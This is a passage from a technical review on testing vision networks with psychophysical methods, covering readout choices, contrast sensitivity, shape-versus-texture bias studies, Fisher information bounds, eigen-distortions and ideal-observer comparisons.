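Vila-Tomás and colleagues ask which layer to read, how to combine many activations into one decision variable, and whether the readout counts as part of the model. A researcher has to settle these questions before running such a test.

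They also distinguish artificial physiology, which records single units or layers, from artificial psychophysics, which turns a network's responses into a decision about visibility. A psychophysical test can copy the human procedure, for example by adjusting one light until it matches another, or use an idealized version that measures how much each light changes the response. These two methods may give different curves.

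Their paper, based on a talk from 2022, proposes ten tests of low-level vision:

- sensitivity to different wavelengths
- the way brightness and colour responses level off and adapt to the background
- contrast sensitivity for grey patterns
- contrast sensitivity for coloured patterns
- the patterns of light and colour to which individual units respond
- the way responses level off as contrast rises
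- how that levelling off varies with spatial frequency
- masking by a background with more or less contrast
- masking by a background with a similar spatial frequency
- masking by a background with a similar orientation

The tests covered three models. BioMultiLayer has four stages whose form and parameters come mostly from vision science. PerceptNet resembles AlexNet but learned to predict how distorted people say an image is. Bio-U-Net has the same type of encoder as PerceptNet but learned to divide images into labelled regions.

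To plot contrast sensitivity, the researchers gave each model noise patterns at different spatial frequencies, all with a contrast of 0.05. They measured the Euclidean distance between each pattern and a plain image of the same average colour in the model's last layer. For grey patterns, BioMultiLayer's curve peaked at about 4 cycles per degree. Its colour curves were lower and low-pass, as in people. PerceptNet was band-pass for grey patterns but also for coloured ones, and it responded more strongly to yellow–blue patterns than to grey ones. Bio-U-Net's response to grey patterns grew as the patterns became finer.

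PerceptNet and Bio-U-Net had similar encoders and were tested with the same readout, so the difference between their curves must come mainly from training. Both the training task and the training images differed, however.

These curves show the size of a response at one contrast, which is not quite the same as sensitivity. Their heights cannot be converted directly into thresholds, because the responses do not always grow in proportion to contrast. If they did, a response twice as large would mean half the threshold. BioMultiLayer's responses level off as contrast rises, while PerceptNet's responses to grey patterns grow roughly linearly or faster.

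The results also depended on which layer was read. BioMultiLayer's sensitivity to different wavelengths looked human in the first layer but much less so in the fourth. For brightness on backgrounds of different luminance, the first layer's responses were not human-like, while the fourth layer's were closer. A researcher who read only one layer would get one of these two results wrong. The model's designers could choose layers to match stages of the visual system, but a general-purpose network provides no such basis for choosing.

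The most direct test of the readout is in the paper's supplement, which calculates contrast sensitivity functions for all three models with six readouts at every layer. Because the weights and images stay the same, this comparison can separate a network's properties from those of the readout. The main text cites it to illustrate the effects of readout and location, but gives no numbers from it.

The researchers estimated how narrowly the models' internal filters respond to spatial frequency by adding a background pattern and seeing which parts of the sensitivity curve dropped. They also mapped individual filters by recording responses to single points of light, which provides a check on the first method. For BioMultiLayer, both methods indicated separate filters for different frequencies. For PerceptNet, backgrounds of any frequency weakened responses to patterns of every frequency, and the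 filters in its last layer were all the same size. Because the two methods agree, the difference between the models is less likely to come from one particular readout.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues found that BioMultiLayer had an average correlation with human behaviour of 0.68 across all their measures, compared with 0.26 for PerceptNet and 0.20 for Bio-U-Net. The last two did not differ significantly. BioMultiLayer had an advantage because its designers built some of the tested properties into it and set other parameters from experiments on people. Its contrast sensitivity curves are better evidence than the overall average, since nobody fitted the model to them directly. Vila-Tomás and colleagues warn that the average depends on which properties researchers include.

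### When the task shapes the curve

An experimental task can produce a human-like curve almost by itself. In a hue-cancellation experiment, a person looks at a coloured light and adds another light until a particular hue disappears. Green light, for example, cancels the red in an orange light. Plotting the amount needed at each wavelength gives a curve that textbooks treat as evidence for red–green and yellow–blue channels in the visual system.

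*Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* (2023) applied the hue cancellation task to networks with different internal colour representations. Even a network that passed its input through unchanged produced human-like curves, as long as the input came from three types of colour receptor. The choice of cancelling lights affected the curves far more than the choice of network did. Matching human curves on this task is therefore poor evidence that a network represents colour as people do, and the result also casts doubt on the usual interpretation of the human data.

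A researcher can ask a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text, whether a pattern is visible. Vila-Tomás and colleagues see this as a way to avoid distance measures. The model gives its own answer, as did UNREAL, an agent that Leibo and colleagues tested on contrast. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) recorded the share of "yes" answers at each contrast, fitted an S-shaped Weibull curve, and defined the threshold as the contrast at which the curve reaches 50% "yes".

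The wording of the question can change how readily a model answers "yes", and so shift this threshold. For the same image, a model might answer "yes" to "Is there any pattern?" but "no" to "Can you clearly see a pattern?" The question therefore acts as part of the readout. The study's estimates were highly sensitive to wording. It averaged the results over several prompts to get one curve per model, and also analysed each prompt separately.

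If a new wording raised every threshold by the same factor, the sensitivity curve would drop but keep its shape on a logarithmic scale. A change that affected only some frequencies would also alter the shape. Including blank images would provide the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′. A forced choice would also help, although a model might still be biased towards the first or second image.

### Features that recur across readouts

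The most common feature is a band-pass curve for grey patterns. It appeared with Akbarinia's trained classifier, with distances in Li's denoising networks, and with Dekel's L1 measure in VGG-19. It also appeared in PerceptNet and, roughly, in DINOv2. These results make it unlikely that the shape comes only from training a classifier to compare contrast. But the curve is not a general property of trained networks, since Bio-U-Net and many of the encoders that Cai and colleagues tested did not show it under the readouts used.

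Low-pass curves for colour appear less consistently. Akbarinia and colleagues found them with a trained classifier, and BioMultiLayer showed them with a Euclidean distance. PerceptNet did not show them, and the encoders in Cai's study lacked the shift toward coarse patterns. These studies differed in both network and readout, so either could explain the disagreement.

The position of the peak has little meaning for most of these networks, because the researcher decides how many pixels correspond to one degree of vision. Cai and colleagues used 60 pixels per degree and acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary. Using 30 instead would move a peak from 4 cycles per degree to 2 without changing any activations. The height of the curve is just as uncertain, because it depends on how much change counts as detection or, for a language model, on its bias toward answering "yes".

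## Shape against texture measured with different readouts

People recognize objects mainly by shape. In 2017, researchers reported that a network trained on ImageNet also prefers shape, and in 2018 others reported that such networks prefer texture. Later studies applied new readouts to the same images and new images to the same kinds of network, which helps separate the effect of the readout from that of the images. Most of these studies report their results as shape bias, the share of choices that follow an object's shape when shape conflicts with another cue.

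### Shape against colour

From about the age of two, children who learn a new word for an object tend to extend it to other objects of the same shape. Ritter and colleagues adapted the experiment behind this finding for Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each trial had a probe object and two comparison objects, one with the probe's shape but a different colour and one with its colour but a different shape. The readout was a nearest-neighbour rule that chose the comparison object whose final-layer activations were closer to the probe's.

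The shape bias was 0.68 on 50 triples from a psychology laboratory (ten sets of objects, each on five backgrounds). It was 0.97 on 30 triples of objects on white backgrounds that the researchers found by web search.

Fifteen copies of Inception that started from different random weights reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their shape biases on the laboratory images varied, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Ritter and colleagues call this strong variability, but on 50 triples, 0.05 is only two or three choices. At the start of training, the averages were 0.45 on the laboratory images and 0.59 on the other images, so training increased the preference for shape.

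Ritter and colleagues also tested a trained readout called a matching network. They froze Inception and trained the module on top of it to label a new image after seeing one example of each category. Its shape bias was 0.70 on the first set and 1.0 on the second. Across 45 such modules, the bias closely followed that of the Inception copy underneath. The preference for shape over colour therefore also appeared with this readout, but the two readouts are fairly similar because both compare images by cosine distance.

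### One object's shape with another's texture

Geirhos and colleagues tested shape against texture instead, and used the networks' own classifications as the readout. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles. All four networks in the study had classified every image correctly.

Style transfer then combined an object with a texture. This algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations in a trained network resemble those of the object photograph and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture. Gram matrices are the position-free statistics that de Paolis and colleagues used to group textures. The result might be a cat covered in elephant skin, with the same skin filling the background.

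The researchers made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of the sixteen categories, and left out of the analysis the 80 in which shape and texture belonged to the same category. People and networks then chose among the sixteen categories. The score was

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 96%, compared with 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. These results are compatible with Ritter's, since a network can give more weight to shape than to colour and still more to texture.

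The shape bias formula ignores answers that match neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their own ResNet-50 and reported the shape and texture shares separately. Its answers matched the shape on 11.7% of the images, the texture on 48.4% and neither on the other 40%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%.

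An observer who guesses at random names the shape and the texture equally often, so its shape bias is 50%. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* reports a similar shape bias, 46.6%, for an untrained AlexNet that named the shape correctly on only 5.75% of the images. The paper proposes scoring models by the square root of shape bias times shape accuracy, which lowers the untrained network's score from 0.466 to 0.164. Among more than 100 trained models, none named the shape on more than 52.5% of the images.

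Researchers also differ in how they average shape bias across categories. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median. If three categories had shape biases of 10%, 20% and 60%, the median would be 20% and the mean 30%.

### Were the images fair to people and networks?

People recognized almost all of the textures when they saw them alone, but did much worse with the conflict images. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shapes and report the textures, that group still mostly reported shapes. Hermann and colleagues calculated from these data that the group named the right texture on only 14.2% of trials, where guessing would give 6.25%. The human score of 96% may therefore partly reflect how hard the textures were to identify in these images.

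The networks had the opposite advantage, because style transfer copies the texture statistics that an ImageNet-trained network computes. The images therefore contain the features that such networks detect, and Hermann and colleagues acknowledge that this means the images are not independent of the networks under test.

The response screen may also have encouraged people to choose shape, because its icons showed the outlines of objects. The instructions were neutral, but a person who noticed both a cat's shape and an elephant's skin had to decide which one the question was about.

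*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that neither people nor machines can easily recognize the two cues in many of the images. It proposes a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, whose scores change more consistently when researchers train networks to use shape.

### New readouts for the same images

Hermann and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour readout on the conflict images. For each image, they found the five others with the closest activations by Euclidean distance and used those neighbours' labels to classify it as a shape match, a texture match, both or neither. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, used triples like Ritter's and chose the image with the higher cosine similarity to the probe. The table compares these results with those from category answers and trained decoders.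 All the networks are versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, but in separate training runs.

| Readout | Shape | Texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category answers | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 4.3% | 60.5% | 6.6% |
| More similar of two images | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| Separate linear decoders for shape and texture | 66.2% | 80.9% | Not defined |

The two distance readouts make the network look even more biased towards texture than its own answers do. But the activations could still contain substantial information about shape when the shape bias is only 2%. The shape bias would be zero if the texture match were even slightly closer to the probe in every triple.

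The decoders instead measure whether a linear rule can extract each cue when trained on labels for that cue. Hermann and colleagues froze the network and trained one decoder to name the shapes in the conflict images and another to name the textures. Both did far better than chance with ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. With AlexNet's, the shape decoder reached 77.9% accuracy and the texture decoder 65.6%, but AlexNet's own answers matched the shape on only 19.3% of the images and the texture on 32.1%.

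The decoder test seems to have made shape easier to decode than texture. In each data split, the researchers kept one photograph per shape category and one image per texture category out of training. The size of the test set (483 of 1,200 images) suggests that it contained every conflict image made from any of these held-out images. If so, about three quarters of the test images showed an object photograph that the shape decoder had been trained on in other textures, while only about a sixth used a texture image that the texture decoder had been trained on. Shape's 12-point advantage is therefore weak evidence that AlexNet encodes shape better than texture, and shape accuracy for new photographs could be well below 77.9%.

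In vision-language models, researchers can change the readout by changing the task. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measured shape bias by asking models either to choose a category or to write a caption. Among models that could do both, shape bias averaged 61.6% for the category choice and 63.9% for the caption. Some models' shape bias differed between the tasks by much more than these averages did, so the two tasks are not interchangeable.

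### Where shape information declines

The shape decoder was more accurate than the texture decoder throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers. In the fully connected layers, the shape decoder's accuracy fell and the texture decoder's rose. In ResNet-50, the shape decoder's accuracy fell when the network averaged each feature map over all positions, just before its final layer.

Averaging discards the arrangement of features, which shape depends on. It also reduces the decoder's input from about 100,000 activations to 2,048, so part of the drop may come from having fewer inputs to fit.

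Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. Another of their experiments indicates that this removal explains at most a small part of the texture bias. They trained a new linear classifier for the ImageNet categories directly on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, bypassing the fully connected classification layers. Its shape bias was 33.2%, compared with 29.8% when they retrained the fully connected layers instead.

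The labels used to train the readout mattered far more. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape usually comes with a cat's fur, so a classifier trained on them can rely on either. A decoder trained to name the shape in conflict images has to ignore texture, because texture doesn't predict the right answer. Shape can therefore be easy to decode from a network whose own classifications rarely follow it.

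Other training choices also affect shape bias. Hermann and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% by adding colour distortion, blur and noise to the training images, cropping them less severely and training for longer. Geirhos and colleagues raised it from 22% to 81% by training on Stylized-ImageNet, in which style transfer replaces each photograph's texture with that of a random painting. Both teams measured shape bias from the network's category answers, which cannot separate changes in the features from changes in the final layer.

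### Outlines as a test of shape

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained small readouts on frozen networks to mark which pixels belong to an object, because naming a shape does not require knowing exactly where the object's edges are. They scored the overlap between the marked area and the true one, with 100 for a perfect match.

| ResNet-50 | One-layer readout | Three-layer readout |
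|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained on outlines together with the readout | 80.2 | 82.2 |

A three-layer readout on the frozen ImageNet network did almost as well as a network trained for the task. The readout itself contributed a good deal, since the extra layers raised the score by ten points even on a network with random weights.

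The one-layer readout scored 44.7 on the first of ResNet-50's five stages, 70.8 on the fourth and 70.6 on the fifth. This rise is compatible with the decline Hermann and colleagues found, because the fifth stage comes before the network averages over positions. Readouts that combined several stages reached 77.3, so the early stages hold some information about outlines that is harder to extract from the last one.

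The three-layer readout did not recover better outlines from ordinary photographs when the network had a higher shape bias. It scored 76.4 on a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, slightly below the 79.8 it scored on one with ordinary training. On stylized test images, the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet did better, scoring 60.3 against 45.7. Training on stylized images therefore seems to make the encoding of shape less dependent on texture, without increasing how much shape information a readout can extract from ordinary images.

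Islam and colleagues also estimated how many units encode shape and how many encode texture. They compared a unit's activations for pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and for pairs with the same texture but different shapes. A high correlation for either kind of pair counts towards the cue that the two images share. In ResNet-50's last stage, they assigned 17% of units to shape and 34% to texture. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the figures were 26% and 23%.

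These percentages are hard to take literally. The method assigned 13% of units to shape even in BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 whose units each take input from a patch of only 9 by 9 pixels. A patch that small cannot contain the outline of a whole object, so the method must also count small pieces of contour as shape if they stay the same when the texture changes.

### Removing the background texture

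Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that the conflict images themselves exaggerated the networks' preference for texture. A real object's texture ends at its edge, but style transfer also applies texture to the background. They repeated their similarity test at six levels of fading the background to white, using 33,600 triples at each level.

ResNet-50 had the 2% shape bias in the table with the original background, but slightly preferred shape with a white one. Two vision transformers and a convolutional network trained on video from a child's head-mounted camera reached a shape bias of about 70% to 80%. A ResNet-50 trained without labels with the DINO method reached nearly 100%.

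Geirhos and colleagues used category answers and Tartaglini and colleagues used similarity, but this change of readout cannot explain the rise in shape bias. On the original images, the similarity readout gave a lower shape bias than category answers did. Tartaglini and colleagues also report in a footnote that they repeated the experiment with category answers for all the networks trained on labels and found "a very similar pattern of results". They give no figures, but the comparison suggests that the background texture explains much of the reversal.

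*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found the same effect in a much larger set of networks. Removing the background texture from the conflict images consistently raised the shape-bias scores of 86 trained networks, even after correcting for accuracy. The increase was as large as the one from training on stylized images. A higher score therefore does not by itself show that a network represents shape better.

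One simple explanation is the size of the background. If an object fills a third of the image, a texture that covers the whole image contributes to three times as many positions as one confined to the object. ResNet-50 averages over all positions, so the background gets twice as much weight as the object.

Networks can still favour texture over shape when the background is white. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture images and placed them on white. The networks' category answers still favoured texture, but less strongly. The silhouettes lacked the internal contours that style transfer partly preserves, such as the eyes of a cat, so they gave the networks less shape to recognize.

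### What untrained networks show

A ResNet-50 with random weights had a weak shape bias on the original conflict images and a strong one on white backgrounds. One likely reason is that a shape match always came from the same object photograph as the probe. The two images therefore had identical outlines in the same place and white pixels in exactly the same positions, which even a comparison of raw pixels could detect.

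To reduce the overlap, Tartaglini and colleagues shrank the objects and moved them to random positions. All the networks still chose shape more often than texture, so exact alignment cannot be the only reason for this preference.

A final experiment used 16 simple shapes and 16 textures that did not belong to familiar categories. With these images in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape close to 50% of the time, which makes it a useful baseline. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and two vision transformers chose shape more often than their untrained counterparts. This is better evidence of a learned preference for shape than the high scores on the altered conflict images. However, the preference was weaker than with familiar objects, and some networks favoured texture when the shapes were large.

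### Removing one cue at a time

A network may classify by texture when shape and texture conflict, yet still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured dependence on each cue by weakening it and recording how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting images to grey.

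Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs into sixteen categories. This time people chose from written category names, which avoided the possible influence of outline icons. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
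| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training gave very different results, which supports the second conclusion.

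The evidence that local shape matters more than texture is weaker because the manipulations were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. A larger drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that the researchers damaged one cue more than the other.

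The comparison with people avoids this problem because people and the network saw the same altered images. Reducing texture lowered people's accuracy by 2% and the standard ResNet-50's by about 20%. The network therefore depended on texture more than people did, as the conflict experiments also suggested, though it did not depend on texture alone.

The readout seems to matter little here. The researchers used the summing rule and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5. They report that choosing the most probable category instead gave nearly identical profiles. But both rules use the networks' own final layers, so the study does not show what a new decoder could recover from the shuffled or smoothed images.

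### A texture-like representation in the human brain

Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, tested an assumption often made in comparisons of shape and texture, that people choose shape because the human visual system represents shape. They used photographs of objects and synthetic images that contained similar features in scrambled positions. People easily picked out the real object. The researchers then built simulated observers that made the same choice from distances between patterns of activity recorded in brain regions that respond strongly to particular categories of object. These observers could not do the task, and neither could observers built the same way from ImageNet-trained networks.

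The brain activity did contain some of the missing information. When the researchers fitted weights for individual images, the readout became more sensitive to whether the features were in their natural arrangement. Jagadeesh (2022) concludes in *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* that visual cortex provides a set of complex features, which attention and the current task then select and combine.

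If this is right, human shape bias comes partly from a flexible readout. A person looking for a cat can give more weight to the features that distinguish its shape, whereas an ImageNet network applies the same final weights to every image. A network's texture-based answers would then be poor evidence that its internal representation differs from the human one. A fair comparison of the two representations would use the same kind of readout for both, equally free to adapt to the task.

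Another possible explanation for the brain data is that the scans missed individual neurons that respond to the arrangement of features, because each point in a scan averages the activity of a very large number of neurons. The improved readout also had weights fitted to particular images, and people may not use the information this way.

Recordings from individual neurons suggest a more gradual change from texture to objects. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used two image generators to search for the images that made each neuron respond most. One generator tended to produce texture-like images, and the other recognizable objects. The object generator became relatively more effective at later stages of the visual system. But the generators also differed in architecture and training, and the study did not establish which of their differences the neurons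 responded to.

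## Theoretical limits and simulations in which the true answer is known

When a network does badly in a psychophysical test, a better readout might have improved the result. Researchers can avoid this doubt by calculating a mathematical bound on how well the best possible readout would do, though this requires an assumption about noise. They can also check their analysis by simulating data from a known model and seeing whether the analysis finds that model.

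### The best linear readout

Suppose a change in the stimulus shifts the mean activations of a layer by Δ, a list with one entry per unit. The noise has a covariance matrix C, which contains the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair. A linear readout with weights w then has

d′ = wᵀΔ / √(wᵀCw)

The top is the shift in the weighted sum, and the bottom is the sum's standard deviation. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing, so only the direction of w matters. To find the best direction, let u = C^(1/2)w, which gives

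d′ = uᵀ(C^(−1/2)Δ) / ‖u‖

This is largest when u points in the same direction as C^(−1/2)Δ. The best weights are therefore C⁻¹Δ, or any multiple of it, and

best d′ = √(ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ)

*Closed-Loop Estimation of Retinal Network Sensitivity by Local Empirical Linearization*, a study of the retina, reaches the same result, although its experiments used Δ itself as the weights.

The difference between Δ and C⁻¹Δ matters when noise is correlated. Take two units whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a pattern that raises the first unit's mean by 1 and does not affect the second. Using Δ as the weights reads only the first unit and gives a d′ of 1. The best weights are (1, −0.8), which give a d′ of 1.67. The second unit carries no signal, but subtracting it removes much of the shared noise. In the earlier two-unit example, the noise was independent, so the unresponsive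 unit got no weight.

If the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance with and without the pattern, no nonlinear readout can do better than this.

### Fisher information

Thresholds depend on small changes in a stimulus, and Fisher information measures how much such changes affect the responses. For a stimulus property s and a noisy response r, it is

F(s) = E[(∂ log p(r|s) / ∂s)²]

where p(r|s) is the probability of r given s, and E is the average over responses. F is large if a slight change in s makes the usual responses much more or less likely. For Gaussian noise that does not depend on the stimulus, this becomes

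F = f′ᵀC⁻¹f′

where f′ is the rate at which each unit's mean activation changes with s. A small change δ shifts the means by about δf′. Putting this into the formula for the best d′ gives δ√F, so the lowest possible threshold at d′ = 1 is 1/√F. If s is the tilt of a grating in degrees and F is 4, no readout can have a threshold below half a degree.

With other kinds of noise, f′ᵀC⁻¹f′ is called linear Fisher information and measures only the information a linear decoder can recover. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* notes that it depends only on the means and covariances of the responses. It would be zero for a stimulus that changed the variance of the responses but not their means. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* estimates it from recorded neurons by fitting a linear decoder and checking it on held-out trials, so even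 this bound can depend in practice on how well the decoder is fitted.

Fisher information is also of little use for assessing large differences between stimuli. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) compares two units whose activations change equally steeply at every stimulus value, but one keeps rising while the other rises and then falls. They have the same Fisher information everywhere, but the second gives the same activation for some stimuli that are far apart.

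### A network has no noise to measure

A frozen network is deterministic, so without assumed noise, any change that altered even one activation would be detectable and the threshold would be zero. Researchers usually assume independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in every unit, which turns the bound back into the Euclidean distance divided by σ. They then have to choose the noise instead of the weights.

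Different noise assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a unit's mean activation is s², where s is stimulus strength. The table gives the smallest detectable increase in s, calculated as the standard deviation of the activation divided by the slope 2s.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Threshold at s = 1 | Threshold at s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.1) | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Grows with the square root of the mean (0.1s) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
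| Grows with the mean (0.1s²) | 0.05 | 0.2 |

As the stimulus gets stronger, the threshold falls in the first row, stays the same in the second and rises in the third, although the activations are identical in all three. The noise in the second row resembles Poisson noise, in which the variance is proportional to the mean, a common assumption for the spike counts of neurons. The third row follows Weber's law, under which the threshold is a fixed fraction of the stimulus.

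Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, show how general this problem is. For any measured sensitivity curve D(s), one can pick any steadily increasing mean response μ(s) and make it fit by setting the noise to

σ(s) = |μ′(s)| / D(s)

They estimated people's unknown mean internal response from ratings of perceived intensity. A network's mean response is known but its noise is not, so a researcher free to choose the noise could make almost any unit with steadily increasing activation match a human sensitivity curve.

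Some conclusions depend less on the assumed noise. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the squared size of the change in the activations of VGG16, ResNet18 and vision transformers when a striped patch rotates slightly. Using this measure amounts to assuming equal Gaussian noise. The networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, as people are, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. Networks with random weights did not show it. Training on photographs rotated by 45° moved some of the sensitivity to diagonal orientations, but not all of it, so the architecture contributes too. The noise assumption was the same for every network, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

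Experimenters can measure the noise in real neurons. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) tried to match recordings from different mice by visual area or by depth within the primary visual cortex. Using Fisher information with the measured noise, it found the right match 45.8% of the time in one set of recordings and 46.6% in another. Without the measured noise, the figures were 22.2% and 29.3%. The noise evidently carries information about the neurons' location, and a frozen network has no equivalent noise.

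### Image changes that should be most and least visible

Experimenters can also use Fisher information to choose which images to show people. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) treated every pixel of a photograph as a stimulus property, which turns F into a matrix with one row and one column per pixel. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue should be the easiest pattern to see when added to the photograph, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue should be the hardest. Berardino and colleagues call these patterns eigen-distortions.

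The matrix is too large to store, but a program can calculate its product with any image. The program starts with an image of random noise, multiplies it by the matrix, rescales the result to a fixed length, and repeats these steps until the image stops changing. This gives the most visible distortion, and a variant of the procedure gives the least visible one.

If λ is the eigenvalue of a distortion, its threshold should be at least β/√λ, where β depends on the unknown overall noise level. Dividing one threshold by the other removes β. If people's thresholds are a constant multiple of this bound, then

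T_least / T_most = √(λ_most / λ_least)

Only the assumption that all units are equally noisy remains.

People saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the more distorted one. Each distortion had 120 trials, and the threshold was the amount at which people were right 75% of the time. A model's score is the average natural logarithm of the ratio between the human thresholds for the distortions it predicts to be least and most visible. If people needed 20 times as much of the first distortion as of the second, the score would be about 3. A model that predicts the wrong distortions gets a low score.

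Ten people judged distortions generated from six layers of VGG16 for six photographs. Early layers predicted visibility better than later ones. The distortions predicted to be most visible were easier to see when they came from deeper layers, but so, in general, were those predicted to be nearly invisible. The deeper layers were therefore insensitive to changes that people notice.

Unequal noise might change the ranking of the layers, but it cannot fully explain this failure. The sixth layer has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some small image changes must leave its activations almost unchanged. No readout of that layer alone can detect such a change, whatever noise is assumed. If people can see the change, they must be using information the layer discards.

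Berardino and colleagues then compared models fitted to human ratings of distorted images.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Correlation with ratings of new images |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer convolutional network | 436,908 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 with weighted layers | 13 | 0.84 |
| Model of early vision (On-Off) | 12 | 0.82 |

The models are nearly equal by this measure, but 19 people's judgements of the eigen-distortions showed clear differences between them. The model of early vision simulates a relay station between the eye and the cortex, where cells adjust their responses to local brightness and contrast. It did much better than the other two models, which did slightly worse than the early layers of the original VGG16. Simpler versions of it that kept at least one of the two adjustments also did better than every layer of VGG16.

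Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, extended the method to more than two models. They searched for a pair of distortions whose relative visibility differs most across the models. Among other comparisons, they used it to compare standard networks with versions trained to have a higher shape bias, but they did not measure human thresholds for the resulting images.

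### Noise in the image instead of the network

When the images themselves are noisy, researchers do not have to add noise to the network. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, simulated a camera whose pixels each count about 300 photons on average. Photon counts vary randomly according to a Poisson distribution, so two pictures of the same scene differ. The task was to decide whether a known faint pattern was present.

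For this task, it is possible to calculate the ideal observer's rule. Let αᵢ be the expected count at pixel i without the pattern, βᵢ the expected count with it, and Nᵢ the actual count. The evidence for the pattern is

Σ Nᵢ ln(βᵢ/αᵢ) − Σ(βᵢ − αᵢ)

If both cases are equally common, the ideal observer answers "present" whenever this is above zero.

Reith and Wandell compared this rule with ResNet-18 and a linear SVM that worked directly on the pixels. They defined the threshold as the contrast that gives a d′ of 1.5. The table shows how far contrast sensitivity fell below the ideal.

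| Pattern | ResNet-18 | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3% | 63% |
| Faces | 6% | about two thirds |
| Repeating textures | 18% | 64% |
| Irregular textures | about two thirds | about two thirds |
| Stripes with the pixels scrambled | 70% | about 62% |

ResNet-18 was also close to ideal for discs of all sizes, and for a small striped patch that could appear in any of 16 places. It did badly on textures that do not repeat regularly across the image. Scrambling the pixels does not affect the ideal observer, which adds up the evidence pixel by pixel in any order, but it does affect a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere and so depends on recurring structure. VGG-16 and AlexNet had the same weakness, and were only about half as sensitive to faces as the ideal observer.

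Some of the shortfall might come from too little training. Reith and Wandell used 300,000 training images because ResNet-18 had stopped improving on stripes by that point. Irregular textures may need more.

A fitted linear readout can perform far worse than the best linear rule, as the SVM did. The ideal observer's evidence is a weighted sum of the pixel counts plus a constant, so a linear classifier could in principle match it. The SVM fell 63% short on stripes because it learned poor weights. It had over 56,000 pixels to weight and only 10,000 training images. More images did not help, perhaps because the researchers capped the fitting at 1,000 steps.

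Reith and Wandell trained a new ResNet-18 from scratch for every pattern at every contrast, so each point on a psychometric function comes from a different network. The near-ideal result shows what the architecture can learn when all its layers, including the final one, are trained for the task. It doesn't apply to a network trained on photographs.

Networks not trained for the noise do far worse. In *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) had 18 networks name ImageNet photographs in noise and found an efficiency of about 0.00007. Efficiency is normally the squared ratio of the ideal threshold to the observer's, so the networks needed roughly 120 times as much contrast as the ideal observer. The tasks are very different, however. Naming one of a thousand categories requires knowing what the objects look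 like, and an ideal observer may have a very large advantage if it knows the exact photographs in the test.

### The best readout and the brain's readout

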